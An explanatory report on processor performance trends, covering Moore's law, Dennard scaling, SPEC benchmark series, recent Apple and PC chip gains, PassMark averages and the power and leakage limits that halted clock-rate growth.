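# Trends in processor and storage performance, and whether the CPU plateau will last

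## What is measured and what the end of CPU scaling means

A central processing unit (CPU) is the general-purpose processor that runs a computer's operating system and most ordinary programs. For decades, CPUs became faster by a roughly constant percentage each year, while memory chips and disks gained capacity and became cheaper at similarly steady rates. Around 2004, CPU clock speeds stopped rising, and the speed at which a CPU runs a single program has grown far more slowly since. Improvement in hard disks slowed from about 2010. By contrast, the amount of computation companies used to train artificial intelligence (AI) systems grew faster than CPU speed ever had.

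People describe the change in CPUs as the end of scaling or the end of Moore's law. Those phrases cover several quantities, some of which kept growing long after 2004.

### The parts of a computer

A transistor is a tiny electrical switch. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that contains many transistors (billions, on a current CPU) and the wires that connect them into circuits for adding, comparing and holding numbers. A core is the part of a CPU that carries out instructions, which are small steps such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. CPUs for personal computers had a single core until the mid-2000s, and most now have several. A clock signal synchronizes the circuits. Each beat of the signal is one clock cycle, and the clock frequency is the number of cycles per second. At 1 gigahertz (GHz), or a billion cycles per second, each cycle lasts one nanosecond.

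Memory holds the instructions and data that a program is using. It consists mostly of DRAM chips, which lose their contents when the power goes off. Storage, such as a hard disk or a flash drive, keeps its contents without power and holds far more, but it is much slower. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) reports that on most computers of the time, a fetch from memory took more than 100 times as long as one clock cycle, and a fetch from disk took several orders of magnitude longer than that. Designers reduce the delay with caches, small fast memories on the CPU chip that hold the data a program uses most often. Even so, making a core 10 percent faster rarely makes a program 10 percent faster, because the program spends only part of its running time on work inside the core.

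An accelerator is a chip that does many simple calculations at once. The best known kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which was first designed to draw three-dimensional scenes and which AI companies now use to train their models. According to NVIDIA, the leading designer of GPUs, a CPU runs a few tens of threads, or sequences of operations, in parallel, each as fast as possible. A GPU runs thousands of threads, each more slowly, but gets through much more work in total. It also uses more of its transistors for arithmetic, while a CPU uses more for caches and for controlling the order of work. Training a neural network suits a GPU because it consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, which can easily be split into thousands of pieces.

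For work of that kind the gap was already wide in 2011, when the National Research Council committee credited GPUs with ten or more times the raw arithmetic power of a CPU, and with 10 to 100 times its energy efficiency. Many programs do not split so well. Amdahl's law states the limit: if a share P of a program's running time can be spread over N processors and the rest must run in sequence, the program speeds up by a factor of

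1 / ((1 − P) + P/N).

If 80 percent of a program can run in parallel, a million processors speed it up by a factor of just under 5, because the sequential fifth takes as long as before. Single-thread performance, the speed at which one core runs one sequential program, therefore still matters on machines with many cores, because it limits how soon a particular job can finish. Adding processors alone can raise throughput, the number of jobs a machine completes in an hour.

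### Run time as a product of three factors

The time a core takes over a program breaks down exactly:

run time = instructions × cycles per instruction × time per cycle

*The Performance Equation*, a set of teaching notes from the University of Minnesota Duluth, explains what changes each factor. The number of instructions falls when designers give the processor more powerful instructions, or when the compiler (the software that translates a programmer's code into instructions) works more efficiently. A better algorithm also lowers the number, with no change to the hardware.

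Cycles per instruction fall when a core overlaps its work. A simple instruction usually takes four or more cycles to finish, but a core can start the next one before the previous one is done, which brings the average close to one cycle. Starting several instructions in the same cycle brings it below one. Engineers often quote the inverse, instructions per clock (IPC). Advertised peak IPC can be misleading. The National Research Council committee noted that IBM's Power 7 could complete at most six instructions per cycle, while sophisticated cores of the time averaged slightly more than one on many real programs.

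Time per cycle is the inverse of clock frequency. It falls when transistors switch faster or when designers reduce the work done in each cycle. For decades, transistors switched faster as they shrank. Shortening the cycle also increases power use and heat.

Suppose a program needs one billion instructions on a 2 GHz processor, and half of them take three cycles, 30 percent take four and 20 percent take five. The average is 3.7 cycles, and the run time is 1 billion × 3.7 × 0.5 nanoseconds, or 1.85 seconds. If an engineer cuts the five-cycle instructions to four cycles but has to slow the clock to 1.9 GHz, the average drops to 3.5 cycles, but each cycle lasts longer, and the program runs only 0.43 percent faster. The University of Minnesota Duluth notes call this "probably not worth the effort". Improving one factor often worsens another, so no single factor is a reliable measure of speed.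 Advertisers and journalists nonetheless ranked computers by clock frequency for years.

### Four trends under one name

"Scaling" can refer to growth in any of these quantities:

| Quantity | Usual unit | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Clock frequency | Gigahertz | Faster transistors, less work per cycle, more power |
| Single-thread performance | Score on a standard set of test programs | Higher clock frequency, higher IPC, better caches and compilers |
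| Transistors per chip | Count | Finer manufacturing, larger chips |
| Computing power per dollar | Operations per second per dollar, adjusted for inflation | Any of the above, more cores, specialised designs, cheaper production |

Moore's law concerns the number of transistors per chip. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Gordon Moore, then research director of the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, observed that adding components to a circuit spreads the price of the silicon and the package over more of them, but that crowding also spoils more chips in production. At any time, therefore, a certain number of components gives the lowest cost per component. That number was about 50 in 1965 and had been doubling roughly every year. Moore expected the pace to hold for at least ten years, which meant 65,000 components by 1975. He drew his trend line through only five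 data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

Moore's forecast held up well, and ten years later he explained why the pace would drop. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) split the roughly 65,000-fold growth since 1959 into its causes. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32. Moore attributed the remaining factor of roughly 100 to cleverness in circuit and device design, chiefly in wasting less of the chip's surface. Little waste remained, so he expected only one more factor of four from this source. He therefore predicted that the doubling time would lengthen from one year to about two by the end of the decade. This two-year version is what people now mean by Moore's law, and it does not predict speed.

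The promise about speed came from Dennard scaling, a rule named after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) showed how to make a transistor smaller and keep it working well by reducing every dimension and the voltage by the same factor. The smaller transistor switches faster by that factor (Computer History Museum, *1974*), and it uses so much less power that a square millimetre packed with such transistors runs no hotter than before. While Dennard scaling lasted, every step of Moore's law brought a faster clock almost automatically, so people had little reason to distinguish the two rules.

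When Dennard scaling failed in the 2000s, Moore's law continued, so the four quantities no longer had to rise together. Engineers can still raise single-thread performance at a fixed clock frequency by increasing IPC. A manufacturer can double a chip's computing power per dollar without improving single-thread performance by putting two cores on it for the price of one. If each new factory costs so much more that the cost per transistor stops falling, transistors per chip can keep doubling while computing power per dollar rises little.

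### Growth rates and doubling times

A quantity that grows by a fraction g each year reaches (1 + g)^t times its starting value after t years. It has doubled when (1 + g)^t equals 2, so

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For growth of 52 percent a year this gives 0.693 / 0.419, or about 1.7 years.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Factor after ten years |
|---|---|---|
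| 3% | 23.4 years | 1.3 |
| 12% | 6.1 years | 3.1 |
| 41% (Moore's law, 1975) | 2 years | 32 |
| 52% | 1.7 years | 66 |
| 100% (Moore's law, 1965) | 1 year | 1,024 |
| 400% (AI training compute) | 5.2 months | 9.8 million |

Single-thread performance grew by more than 50 percent a year until about 2004, according to the National Research Council committee, and the rates of 12 and 3 percent are roughly those seen since. At 52 percent a year, a computer that replaced a ten-year-old one was 66 times as fast, whereas at 3 percent it is a third faster, which its owner might not notice. The last row uses the growth rate in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a set of running estimates from a research organisation that tracks the field. The row's ten-year figure is an extrapolation, since the trend only covers the years from 2020.

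Steady exponential growth appears as a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, where each step up multiplies the value by the same amount. A lower growth rate makes the line flatter, and zero growth makes it horizontal.

### Plateau or slowdown

A plateau means no growth, g = 0. A slowdown means that growth continues at a lower rate, and if the new rate holds steady, the growth is still exponential. Writers on computing often confuse the two. The National Research Council committee wrote in its slides that single-processor performance "has plateaued", starting in about 2004, but its full report describes an era of "modest improvement". The report's own figures show that "modest improvement" is the right description of single-thread performance, while "plateau" fits clock frequency much better.

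The opposite error is to call anything that grows a lot exponential. In a short 2014 survey, *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber disputed the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil's claim that "every aspect of information and information technology is growing at an exponential pace". Other popular books had stretched the idea to robotics, medicine and technical progress in general. Muehlhauser and Rieber agreed that exponential trends are surprisingly common in technology, but denied that all information technologies follow them all the time, unless "exponential" is used very loosely.

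They illustrated the loose meaning with an earlier dispute. The researcher Ilkka Tuomi had disputed claims of exponential trends in computing. Kurzweil replied that if Tuomi were right, two computers could never have existed: a machine at MIT in 1967 that cost several million dollars and ran a quarter of a million instructions a second, and a recently bought one that cost $2,000 and ran a billion. Tuomi did not deny that either machine existed. The dispute was over whether the growth rate was constant, and two data points give only the average rate. A 4,000-fold gain in speed is compatible with steady doubling or with fast growth followed by slow growth.

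Muehlhauser and Rieber found that clock speed had stopped growing exponentially in 2004, as Kurzweil knew. Transistors per chip were still growing exponentially, because manufacturers put the extra transistors into additional cores. Computations per dollar were also growing exponentially, while growth in memory and disk storage per dollar had slowed. The break in clock speed is clear, but the finding on computations per dollar is weaker because they had to extend an older data set with figures from hardware review sites. They also doubted that this trend would last, and warned that it might be slowed by "dark silicon", which arises when a chip holds more transistors than it can power at once without overheating.

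Kurzweil usually measures price-performance, which Muehlhauser and Rieber considered reasonable because they thought most people care only about how much they can do per dollar. That is true of a company that runs a million small jobs, or one very large job that can be split into pieces, but not of anyone with a sequential program, who gains nothing from a second core at half the price. Whether computing "stopped scaling" in 2004 therefore depends on the type of work, and AI training can be split.

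The National Research Council committee named power consumption as the constraint that limits a single processor. Whether the CPU plateau will last therefore depends on whether engineers can get around that constraint and whether anyone will still pay them to try. A separate question is whether the plateau limits AI training. Epoch AI attributes the fivefold yearly growth in training compute to more chips working in parallel, longer training runs and better accelerators, and does not list faster CPU cores. But CPUs still prepare the data and direct the accelerators. The performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has risen by only 49 percent a year since 2023, much more slowly than training compute, so it is unclear how long training compute can keep growing at its present rate.

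## Benchmark scores: how fast a single core has improved

Engineers measure single-thread performance by timing a core on a fixed set of programs. The longest series of these measurements comes from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), whose members include competing chip makers such as Intel, AMD, IBM and Arm. SPEC released its first suite of CPU test programs in 1989 and its seventh in 2026.

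### From run times to a score

Most of the test programs are real applications. The 2026 suite includes compilers, a chess engine, a Python interpreter and an ocean model. Madhav, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *SPEC CPU* that SPEC's committee removes random inputs and any code written for one type of processor, so that every machine does the same work. The committee also minimizes disk access and checks that each run gives the right answer. SPEC scores integer programs, which resemble everyday software, separately from floating-point programs, which mostly do scientific calculations. The long-term data series on single-core performance use the integer scores.

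For each program, SPEC divides the time that a fixed reference machine needed by the time that the tested machine needed. The overall score is the geometric mean of these ratios:

score = (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n), where r = reference time / measured time

A machine that runs one of two programs twice as fast as the reference machine, and the other at the same speed, scores √2, or about 1.41. The reference machine for the first two suites was the VAX-11/780, a 5 MHz minicomputer. For the 2026 suite, it is a server with a 32-core chip from 2018. The choice of reference machine doesn't affect comparisons within a suite, because the reference times cancel when one score is divided by another. Testers compile the programs themselves, so the compiler affects these comparisons.

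A SPEC "speed" score depends on how long a machine takes to finish one run of each program, while a "rate" score measures throughput with several copies of each program running at once. A MacBook Pro with Apple's M5 Pro chip scored 7.64 when it ran one copy of the 2026 integer programs, according to SPEC (2026). With 18 copies, one for each core, SPEC lists 82.7 for the same model. No core became faster, so confusing the two kinds of score would lead to a 10.8-fold error here. The increase is less than 18-fold because 12 of the cores are of a slower type and all of them share the same memory.

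### Joining the suites

SPEC replaces its programs every few years, and each suite has its own scale. To build a long series, researchers take machines that ran both an old suite and its successor, work out the typical ratio of new score to old, and multiply all the old scores by it. This assumes that a machine twice as fast as another on the old programs is also twice as fast on the new ones.

Derek Jones, a software researcher, checked that assumption for the 2006 and 2017 suites in Shape of Code's *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* (2025). Jones fitted a curve to the integer scores of 780 systems that had run both:

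2017 score = 0.15 × (2006 score)^0.94

A single conversion factor between the 2006 and 2017 programs would be correct if the exponent were exactly 1. With an exponent of 0.94, a tenfold gain on the 2006 programs corresponds to an 8.7-fold gain on the 2017 programs, and growth of 20 percent a year becomes 18.7 percent. This error is small compared with the changes in growth rate that the series shows, but a series that spans several suites contains several such errors.

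### Five growth rates

The best-known series is in *Computer Architecture*, the textbook by John Hennessy and David Patterson. They chained the integer scores from five benchmark suites and expressed each machine's performance as a multiple of the VAX-11/780's. Lecture slides from Florida State University include the chart from the sixth edition, with its growth rates. Slides from the University at Buffalo include a companion chart that shows the series starting in 1978.

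| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time | Gain over the period | Main cause according to the textbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978–1986 | 22% | 3.5 years | 4.9-fold | Better manufacturing technology |
| 1986–2003 | 52% | 1.7 years | about 1,200-fold | New core designs with simpler instructions |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 3.3 years | 5.2-fold | Power limits slowed growth |
| 2011–2015 | under 12% | over 6 years | under 1.6-fold | Limits of parallel execution |
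| From 2015 | 3.5% | 20 years | 1.1-fold by 2018 | End of Moore's law |

The doubling times and gains are approximate because they are calculated from the growth rates, which are rounded descriptions of scattered data points. Hennessy and Patterson estimate that machines in 2003 were about 25 times faster than they would have been if performance had grown at 22 percent a year. Seventeen years of growth at 52 percent would have made them 42 times faster than that baseline, while a factor of 25 corresponds to growth of about 47 percent a year.

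The companion chart shows clock frequency separately. Between 1986 and 2003, frequency rose by almost 40 percent a year, and other improvements, such as higher IPC, larger caches and better compilers, added about 9 percent a year. Since 2003, frequency has grown by less than 2 percent a year. Almost all of the 23 percent annual performance growth between 2003 and 2011 must therefore have come from other sources, which would have had to improve about twice as fast as before. This acceleration is surprising for a period known for its slowdown, and compilers account for some of it.

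The last rate, 3.5 percent, has the weakest support. Hennessy and Patterson couldn't plot scores from the 2017 suite because too few machines had run it when they drew the chart. The rate is therefore based on two or three years of results, and it became the standard evidence that single cores had almost stopped improving.

### Compilers that use the other cores

Some compilers can take a program written for one core and spread its loops over several cores, provided the steps in each loop do not depend on each other. SPEC allows this automatic parallelisation as long as testers declare it. According to the textbook, the fastest integer results since 2007 all relied on it, typically on chips with four cores, so a series meant to track single-core performance includes work done by other cores.

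The notorious case is libquantum, a program in the 2006 suite that simulates a quantum computer. It spends most of its time in a few simple loops over one large array. Compiler writers learned to rearrange the array and split up the loops, which raised the libquantum score severalfold on the same hardware. The geometric mean only dampens such jumps. The 2006 suite had 12 integer programs, so a tenfold gain on one of them raises the overall score by a factor of 10^(1/12), or 21 percent, even if the other 11 run no faster. That is about as much as six years of growth at 3.5 percent a year.

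In *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012), the programmer Jeff Preshing tried to remove the effect of automatic parallelisation from benchmark scores. Preshing downloaded 5,052 results for 715 CPU models, covering 17 years and three benchmark suites. Dropping every result that used automatic parallelisation would have left none for Intel's Core i3, i5 and i7 chips. Preshing therefore identified the six test programs that gained most from it, including libquantum, and recalculated every score as the geometric mean of the other programs. This method works only if the compilers did not parallelise those other programs.

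Preshing then drew a line by eye through the points for mainstream processors. It rises 28-fold from 1996 to 2004, or 52 percent a year, and 4.6-fold over the following eight years, or 21 percent a year. Growth in floating-point performance slowed from 64 percent a year to the same 21 percent. Putting the six programs back raised many of the 2006-suite scores by up to 25 percent, but it also raised the factors for converting the older scores, so the growth rates hardly changed. Hennessy and Patterson found growth of 23 percent a year for nearly the same years, so automatic parallelisation probably explains little of the growth between 2003 and 2011. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both series use SPEC scores and one of the lines was drawn by hand.

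Chip makers gave lower estimates at the time. Bill Dally of NVIDIA put the growth at about 5 percent a year, and a chart by Chuck Moore of AMD showed single-thread performance falling. Preshing could not find data to confirm either claim. The AMD chart is easier to understand if Intel's chips are excluded from Preshing's data, because Intel made most of the gains after 2004 while AMD focused on adding cores.

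Preshing's list of typical machines also helps to explain why performance per clock cycle rose so fast:

| Available | Processor | Clock frequency | Adjusted score | Score per GHz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2004 | Intel Pentium 4 | 3.2 GHz | 8.1 | 2.5 |
| July 2006 | Intel Core 2 Duo E6300 | 1.87 GHz | 11.4 | 6.1 |
| June 2011 | Intel Pentium G850 | 2.9 GHz | 31.7 | 10.9 |

Intel designed the Pentium 4 for a high clock frequency and accepted that it would do less work per cycle. Intel reversed that choice with the Core 2 Duo, which did 2.4 times as much per cycle. The score per GHz grew by 22 percent a year from 2004 to 2011, but by less than 13 percent a year when measured from 2006. Part of the growth after 2004 was therefore a one-time recovery from an unusual design.

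### Growth since 2018

If the 3.5 percent rate had lasted, a core bought in 2026 would be about a third faster than one bought in 2018. The seventh edition of Hennessy, Patterson and Kozyrakis's *Computer Architecture* came out in November 2025, but the publisher's description gives no new growth rate, so more recent evidence has to come from test results for individual chips. These are clearest for Apple, which has designed the processors in its Macs since the M1 of November 2020.

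In early leaked benchmarks, the M5 of October 2025 was about twice as fast as the M1 on a single thread, according to PC Gamer's *Apple announces new M5 chip with double the per core performance*. At 3.5 percent a year, the gain over the five years between the two chips would have been 19 percent. The M6 went on sale in September 2026, and Timm's *Benchmarks* (2026) collects scores for it from readers of the German website ComputerBase. In Cinebench, which renders a three-dimensional scene, the M6 scored 823 on a single thread and the M5 scored 733. The M6 score comes from one machine and the M5 score from three.

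The yearly rate depends on which chips and dates one picks:

| Start and end | Gain | Time between them | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 (November 2020) to M5 (October 2025) | 100% | 4.9 years | 15% |
| M4 in a tablet (May 2024) to M5 | 10–15% | 1.4 years | 7–10% |
| M4 in Macs (November 2024) to M5 | 10–15% | about 1 year | 10–15% |
| M5 to M6 (September 2026) | 12% | 0.9 years | 13% |

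The two middle rows compare the same chips and differ only in the release date used for the M4. Growth rates measured over longer periods are more reliable, but they can hide a change of pace. For example, growth of 3.5 percent a year from 2015 to 2020 and 15 percent a year from 2020 to 2025 would average 9 percent.

Apple's growth may also be hard to sustain. The M1 ran at up to 3.2 GHz. Tom's Hardware's *Virtualized Windows 11 test shows Apple's M5 destroying Intel and AMD's best* reports 4.6 GHz for the M5. The higher frequency accounts for a factor of 1.44, which leaves a factor of 1.39, or about 7 percent a year, for work done per cycle. Apple could raise the frequency because it started well below its competitors. *CPU performance end 2025* (2025), an online table of processors, lists 6.0 GHz for Intel's Core i9-14900K of 2023. As Apple approaches that frequency, it will meet the limits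 on power and heat that stopped Intel.

There is less evidence for Intel and AMD. PC Gamer also considers gains of 10 to 15 percent normal for a new generation of PC chips. But Apple releases a new generation almost every year, while AMD has introduced a new core design roughly every two years, so the same gains amount to 5 to 7 percent a year for AMD. A reader who commented on Jones's post in 2025 estimated that a high-end PC was about twice as fast as one from 2018, or 10 percent a year, though this was an impression and may have included the benefit of extra cores. A rate between 5 and 10 percent a year seems likely for PC processors, which is faster than the textbook's last figure but no faster than its figure for 2011 to 2015.

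Comparisons at a single date are easier to find, but they disagree about how far apart the companies are. Tom's Hardware reported a test in which the M5 scored 1,600 points on one thread, against 952 for Intel's Core i9-14900KS and 867 for AMD's Ryzen 9 9950X3D. The 68 percent lead over Intel may be exaggerated, because an unknown enthusiast ran the test and used a version of a synthetic benchmark (a small program written only for testing) compiled for Arm chips. ServeTheHome, a website that reviews servers, ran the new SPEC programs unofficially on single cores. Intel and AMD scored almost the same, and an Arm core in an NVIDIA chip had the highest integer average.

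### Why average scores fell in 2025

In February 2025, several technology websites reported that CPU performance had fallen for the first time in 20 years. Their source was PassMark, whose testing software many PC owners run on their own machines. Tom's Hardware's *PassMark sees the first yearly drop in average CPU performance* (2025) reports that the average laptop score fell 3.4 percent, from 14,632 in 2024 to 14,130, and the average desktop score fell 0.5 percent, from 26,436 to 26,311.

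The 2025 averages covered only 41 days, according to Club386's *Average CPU performance falls for first time in over 20 years* (2025). Over all of 2024, the desktop average had risen by 9.5 percent and the laptop average by 13.9 percent. PassMark warns in the notes to its *Year on Year Performance* (2024) that figures from the first weeks of a year are less accurate than those from the end. However, Notebookcheck's *New AMD and Intel chips fail to prevent first-time CPU performance stagnation* (2025) reports that the company could not remember a similar dip in earlier years.

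Even a full year's average would be a poor guide to the best available core, because it depends on who runs the test and what computers they own. If 60 percent of users have a mid-range chip that scores 20,000 and 40 percent have a fast chip that scores 40,000, the average is 28,000. If both kinds of chip are 5 percent faster a year later, but only 30 percent of users have the fast kind, the average falls 2.5 percent to 27,300. PassMark suggested that buyers might have moved to cheaper or more power-efficient machines, and also considered that Windows 11 or unwanted preinstalled software might be slowing computers down.

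The main PassMark score also counts all the cores of a chip. A second PassMark chart shows only the top chips. Its desktop line jumped 58.6 percent in 2023, when AMD released a 96-core workstation processor, and then stayed flat because no chip with higher throughput followed. Neither chart shows single-thread performance, which PassMark's software has recorded separately since 2012.

### Memory, clock frequency and chip generation

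Since frequency has hardly risen, the recent gains on SPEC's programs need another explanation. Jones looked for one in 9,161 integer results from the 2017 suite, published between 2017 and 2024, and fitted this model:

score = (memory bandwidth)^0.72 × (clock frequency)^0.2 × (a constant for each processor family)

Memory bandwidth, the amount of data that memory can deliver each second, varied by a factor of 2.7 among the systems. Since 2.7^0.72 is about 2, the fastest memory is associated in the model with twice the score of the slowest. Clock frequency varied by a factor of 2.8, but 2.8^0.2 is only 1.23. Jones concluded that frequency had almost no effect on integer performance over this range.

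The conclusion about memory is doubtful, because each generation of chips comes with its own type of memory. Among the nine processors that Li, Jacob and colleagues (2026) tested in *SPEC CPU2026*, a 2017 Intel server chip used memory rated at 2,666 million transfers a second, compared with 3,200 million for a 2021 Intel chip and 4,800 million for a 2023 one. AMD's chips went from 3,200 to 4,800 to 6,000 million between 2021 and 2024. The newer chips also had larger caches and better core designs. Four memory speeds account for 90 percent of the results in Jones's data, so the bandwidth figure mostly indicates the chip's age.

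Jones's constant for each processor family does not solve this problem, because the families are brands such as Xeon Gold, which Intel has used for several generations. If better branch prediction (guessing which instructions come next) arrived together with faster memory, its benefit would count in the model as an effect of the memory. Jones found no connection between a system's clock frequency and its memory speed, but that check does not involve chip generation. Testing the same processor with two speeds of memory would separate the effects, as would adding a term for the year of release to the model.

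The small exponent for frequency may understate its effect. The range of 1.7 to 4.7 GHz suggests that Jones used each chip's nominal frequency, but server chips run well above that when only one core is busy, and measuring frequency inaccurately makes its effect look smaller than it is. The regression is consistent with the view that work per cycle has driven recent progress, but it cannot show how much of that progress is due to memory.

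### A new suite with no inherited programs

The 2026 suite makes it harder to continue the long series. It has 52 benchmarks, up from 43 in the 2017 suite, and Li and colleagues found that all of them use new code and new inputs, even the few that kept an old name. On the same nine processors, the new integer programs caused about twice as many instruction-cache misses as the old ones and less than half as many wrong branch predictions. Switching suites will therefore tend to raise the relative scores of chips with large instruction caches and reduce the advantage of chips with excellent branch predictors. As a result, the factor for converting old scores to new ones will depend on which machines are used to calculate it.

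The integer speed score also no longer measures a single core. Nine of its 13 programs now use several cores by design, which Madhav and colleagues present as filling a gap in the 2017 suite. The runs in SPEC's list of official results use between 18 and 768 threads. A server with 256 cores has the highest score, 8.26, and one with 384 cores scores slightly less. The 18-core MacBook Pro scores 3.90. The ranking is a poor guide to single-thread performance, and adding these scores to the old series would mix two different quantities.

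Other changes make it harder for compiler tricks to inflate the scores, as happened with libquantum. The committee avoided programs that spend most of their time in a few functions. This excluded programs that run AI language models. Once the committee had removed the code written for particular processors, these programs spent 95 percent of their time in one inefficient loop and no longer resembled the software people use. The committee also gave many programs several different inputs, so that a trick that works on one input is less likely to work on all of them. The suite also has more programs, so a trick that does succeed changes the average less.

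One-copy rate runs are the best way to extend the single-core series because each copy uses a single thread, but they are a small part of what SPEC publishes. Li and colleagues counted about 300 results of all kinds in the new suite's first three months, against more than 40,000 for the 2017 suite. Converting scores reliably between the two suites requires many machines that have run both. Differences in compilers will complicate the conversion further. The volunteer who measured the MacBook Pro's speed score used a freely available community compiler, whereas nearly all the server makers used vendor-supported compilers.

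## Chip specifications: why clock rates stopped rising

Raising the clock frequency was once the main way to make cores faster, but frequencies have hardly risen since 2003. Published chip specifications, such as frequency, voltage, power and transistor count, show that heat is the reason. A processor turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat, and by about 2004 a faster clock would have produced more heat than designers could remove cheaply.

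### How smaller transistors stayed cool

A logic circuit represents a 1 or a 0 by a high or low voltage on a wire. Raising the voltage means moving electric charge onto the wire, and the capacitance, C, is the amount of charge per volt. Lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame work out the energy cost. Charging the wire to a voltage V turns CV²/2 into heat and stores another CV²/2, which becomes heat when the wire discharges. One full cycle therefore costs CV². If the clock ticks f times a second and the circuit switches in a fraction a of the cycles, then

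power = a × C × V² × f

Now suppose an engineer divides every length in the circuit by k, and the voltage too. Capacitance is proportional to the area of an electrode divided by the thickness of the insulator beneath it. The area falls by k² and the thickness by k, so C falls by k. Dennard and colleagues showed that the current I also falls by k. A circuit's delay is proportional to CV/I, so it falls by k as well, and the clock can run k times faster. The power of each transistor changes by

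(1/k) × (1/k²) × k = 1/k²

When transistors shrink by a factor of k, k² times as many fit on the same area and each uses 1/k² of the power, so power per area stays constant. According to the National Research Council committee, k is usually 1.4 per manufacturing generation. Each generation therefore fit twice as many transistors on the same area, and each transistor ran 40 percent faster on half the power.

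Dennard and colleagues tested the rule with k = 5. They made one set of transistors with a gate insulator 100 nanometres thick and another with one 20 nanometres thick, and measured how current varied with voltage in each. When they plotted the smaller device's curves on voltage and current scales reduced fivefold, the curves nearly matched those of the larger device. More accurate measurements showed that charge moved about 10 percent less easily in the small transistors.

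Wires scale less well than transistors. When a chip's dimensions shrink by a factor of k, a wire's cross-section falls by k² but its length only by k, so its resistance rises by k. Its capacitance falls by k, so the signal delay along the wire stays the same while the transistors become k times faster. Dennard and colleagues saw that this would make it hard to benefit from faster switching wherever a signal had to travel far across a chip.

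### Shrinking without lowering the voltage

Power rises with the square of the voltage, so the result depends heavily on it. If the voltage stays fixed while the clock still speeds up by a factor of k, each transistor uses as much power as before, but k² times as many fit in the same area, so heat per square millimetre doubles every generation.

| Change per generation | Voltage falls by k, clock rises by k | Voltage falls by √k, clock rises by k | Voltage fixed, clock rises by k | Voltage and clock both fixed |
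|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | 1/k | 1/k | 1/k | 1/k |
| Voltage squared | 1/k² | 1/k | 1 | 1 |
| Frequency | k | k | k | 1 |
| Power per transistor | 1/k² | 1/k | 1 | 1/k |
| Transistors per area | k² | k² | k² | k² |
| Power per area | 1 | k | k² | k |
| Power per area after five generations (k = √2) | 1 | 5.7 | 32 | 5.7 |

Holding the clock still as well only slows the problem down. Heat per area then rises by 40 percent a generation.

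According to the National Research Council committee, the end of Dennard scaling cut the potential performance gain per generation from a factor of almost three to 1.4. Under Dennard scaling, a new chip had twice as many transistors and each was 1.4 times as fast, for a total gain of k³, where k is about 1.4. With voltage and the power budget fixed, a designer can run only half of the new chip. That half has as many transistors as the whole old chip, so the gain comes only from their higher speed.

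Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* (2026) draws the stronger conclusion that, without Dennard scaling, adding transistors would eventually melt the chip. This is true if all the transistors keep switching as fast as they can. Transistor counts still kept growing after Dennard scaling failed, because designers stopped raising clock rates and left more of each chip idle at any moment.

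### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor controls current with an energy barrier. When the voltage on its gate (the control electrode) is above the threshold voltage, the barrier is low and electrons flow. Below the threshold, the barrier stops most electrons, but at any temperature above absolute zero their energies vary, and a few always have enough to get over. These electrons make up the leakage current, which flows even when the transistor is off.

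The share of electrons that can cross falls exponentially with the height of the barrier:

leakage = I₀ × e^(−Vt / (n × 26 mV))

Here Vt is the threshold voltage, 26 millivolts is the thermal energy of an electron at room temperature expressed as a voltage, and n measures how well the gate controls the barrier. In an ideal transistor n is 1, so at room temperature leakage grows tenfold each time the threshold drops by 26 × ln 10, or 60 millivolts. Real transistors need a larger change in threshold for the same tenfold change in leakage. The National Research Council committee gives n as about 1.3 and, as a rule of thumb, 100 millivolts for each tenfold increase, which fits a chip running near 100 °C. By that rule, a 60-millivolt cut raises leakage about fourfold.

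Leakage did not matter for a long time because thresholds were around 800 millivolts. I₀ is about one microampere per micrometre of transistor width, so by the 100-millivolt rule, a billion transistors, each a micrometre wide, would leak a total of 10 microamperes at that threshold. They would leak 1 ampere at 300 millivolts and 100 amperes at 100 millivolts, even when the chip was idle. Modern transistors are much narrower, so they leak less in total, but lowering the threshold still increases leakage by the same factor.

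Designers cannot get around this by lowering the supply voltage alone. The current that drives a circuit is roughly proportional to the supply voltage minus the threshold, so lowering the supply without lowering the threshold makes the circuit slow. They can accept more leakage in exchange for less switching power, and total power for a given speed is lowest when leakage is about 30 percent of switching power. According to the committee, leakage began to constrain scaling at roughly the 130-nanometre process node, and by the 90-nanometre node it affected the power of whole chips. Both voltages have fallen very slowly since.

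Dennard and colleagues had described the flaw in 1974. They wrote that the behaviour of a transistor below its threshold "does not scale as desired", and were particularly concerned about memory chips, which need very low leakage. Making it scale would require dividing the absolute temperature by k too. For their fivefold reduction, that means running the chip at about −213 °C. Some computer makers have tried refrigeration, but the National Research Council committee judged that the cost of cooling usually far exceeds the gain, except perhaps in very large computing centres.

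### Separating better manufacturing from better design

*CPU DB* (2012) describes data that can show how closely real processors followed these rules. Stanford University's VLSI Research Group collected specifications for 790 processors from 17 manufacturers, covering 40 years.

The group wanted to know how much of the growth in performance came from faster transistors and how much from better processor designs. Nobody can rebuild a 1985 processor in a modern factory, so the researchers estimated how it would perform. They used the delay of an inverter, the simplest logic gate, when it drives four copies of itself. Manufacturers often publish this delay, and other gates speed up in about the same proportion. If the delay falls from 100 picoseconds in an old process to 20 in a new one, a processor that ran at 100 MHz in the old process should run at 500 MHz in the new one.

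Main memory would not speed up to match, so the faster core would spend more of its time waiting. The researchers therefore quadrupled the imaginary processor's cache for each doubling of frequency. They relied on an empirical rule that the share of memory requests a cache fails to serve is inversely proportional to the square root of its size. They then compared the old designs with modern ones as if the same factory had made both.

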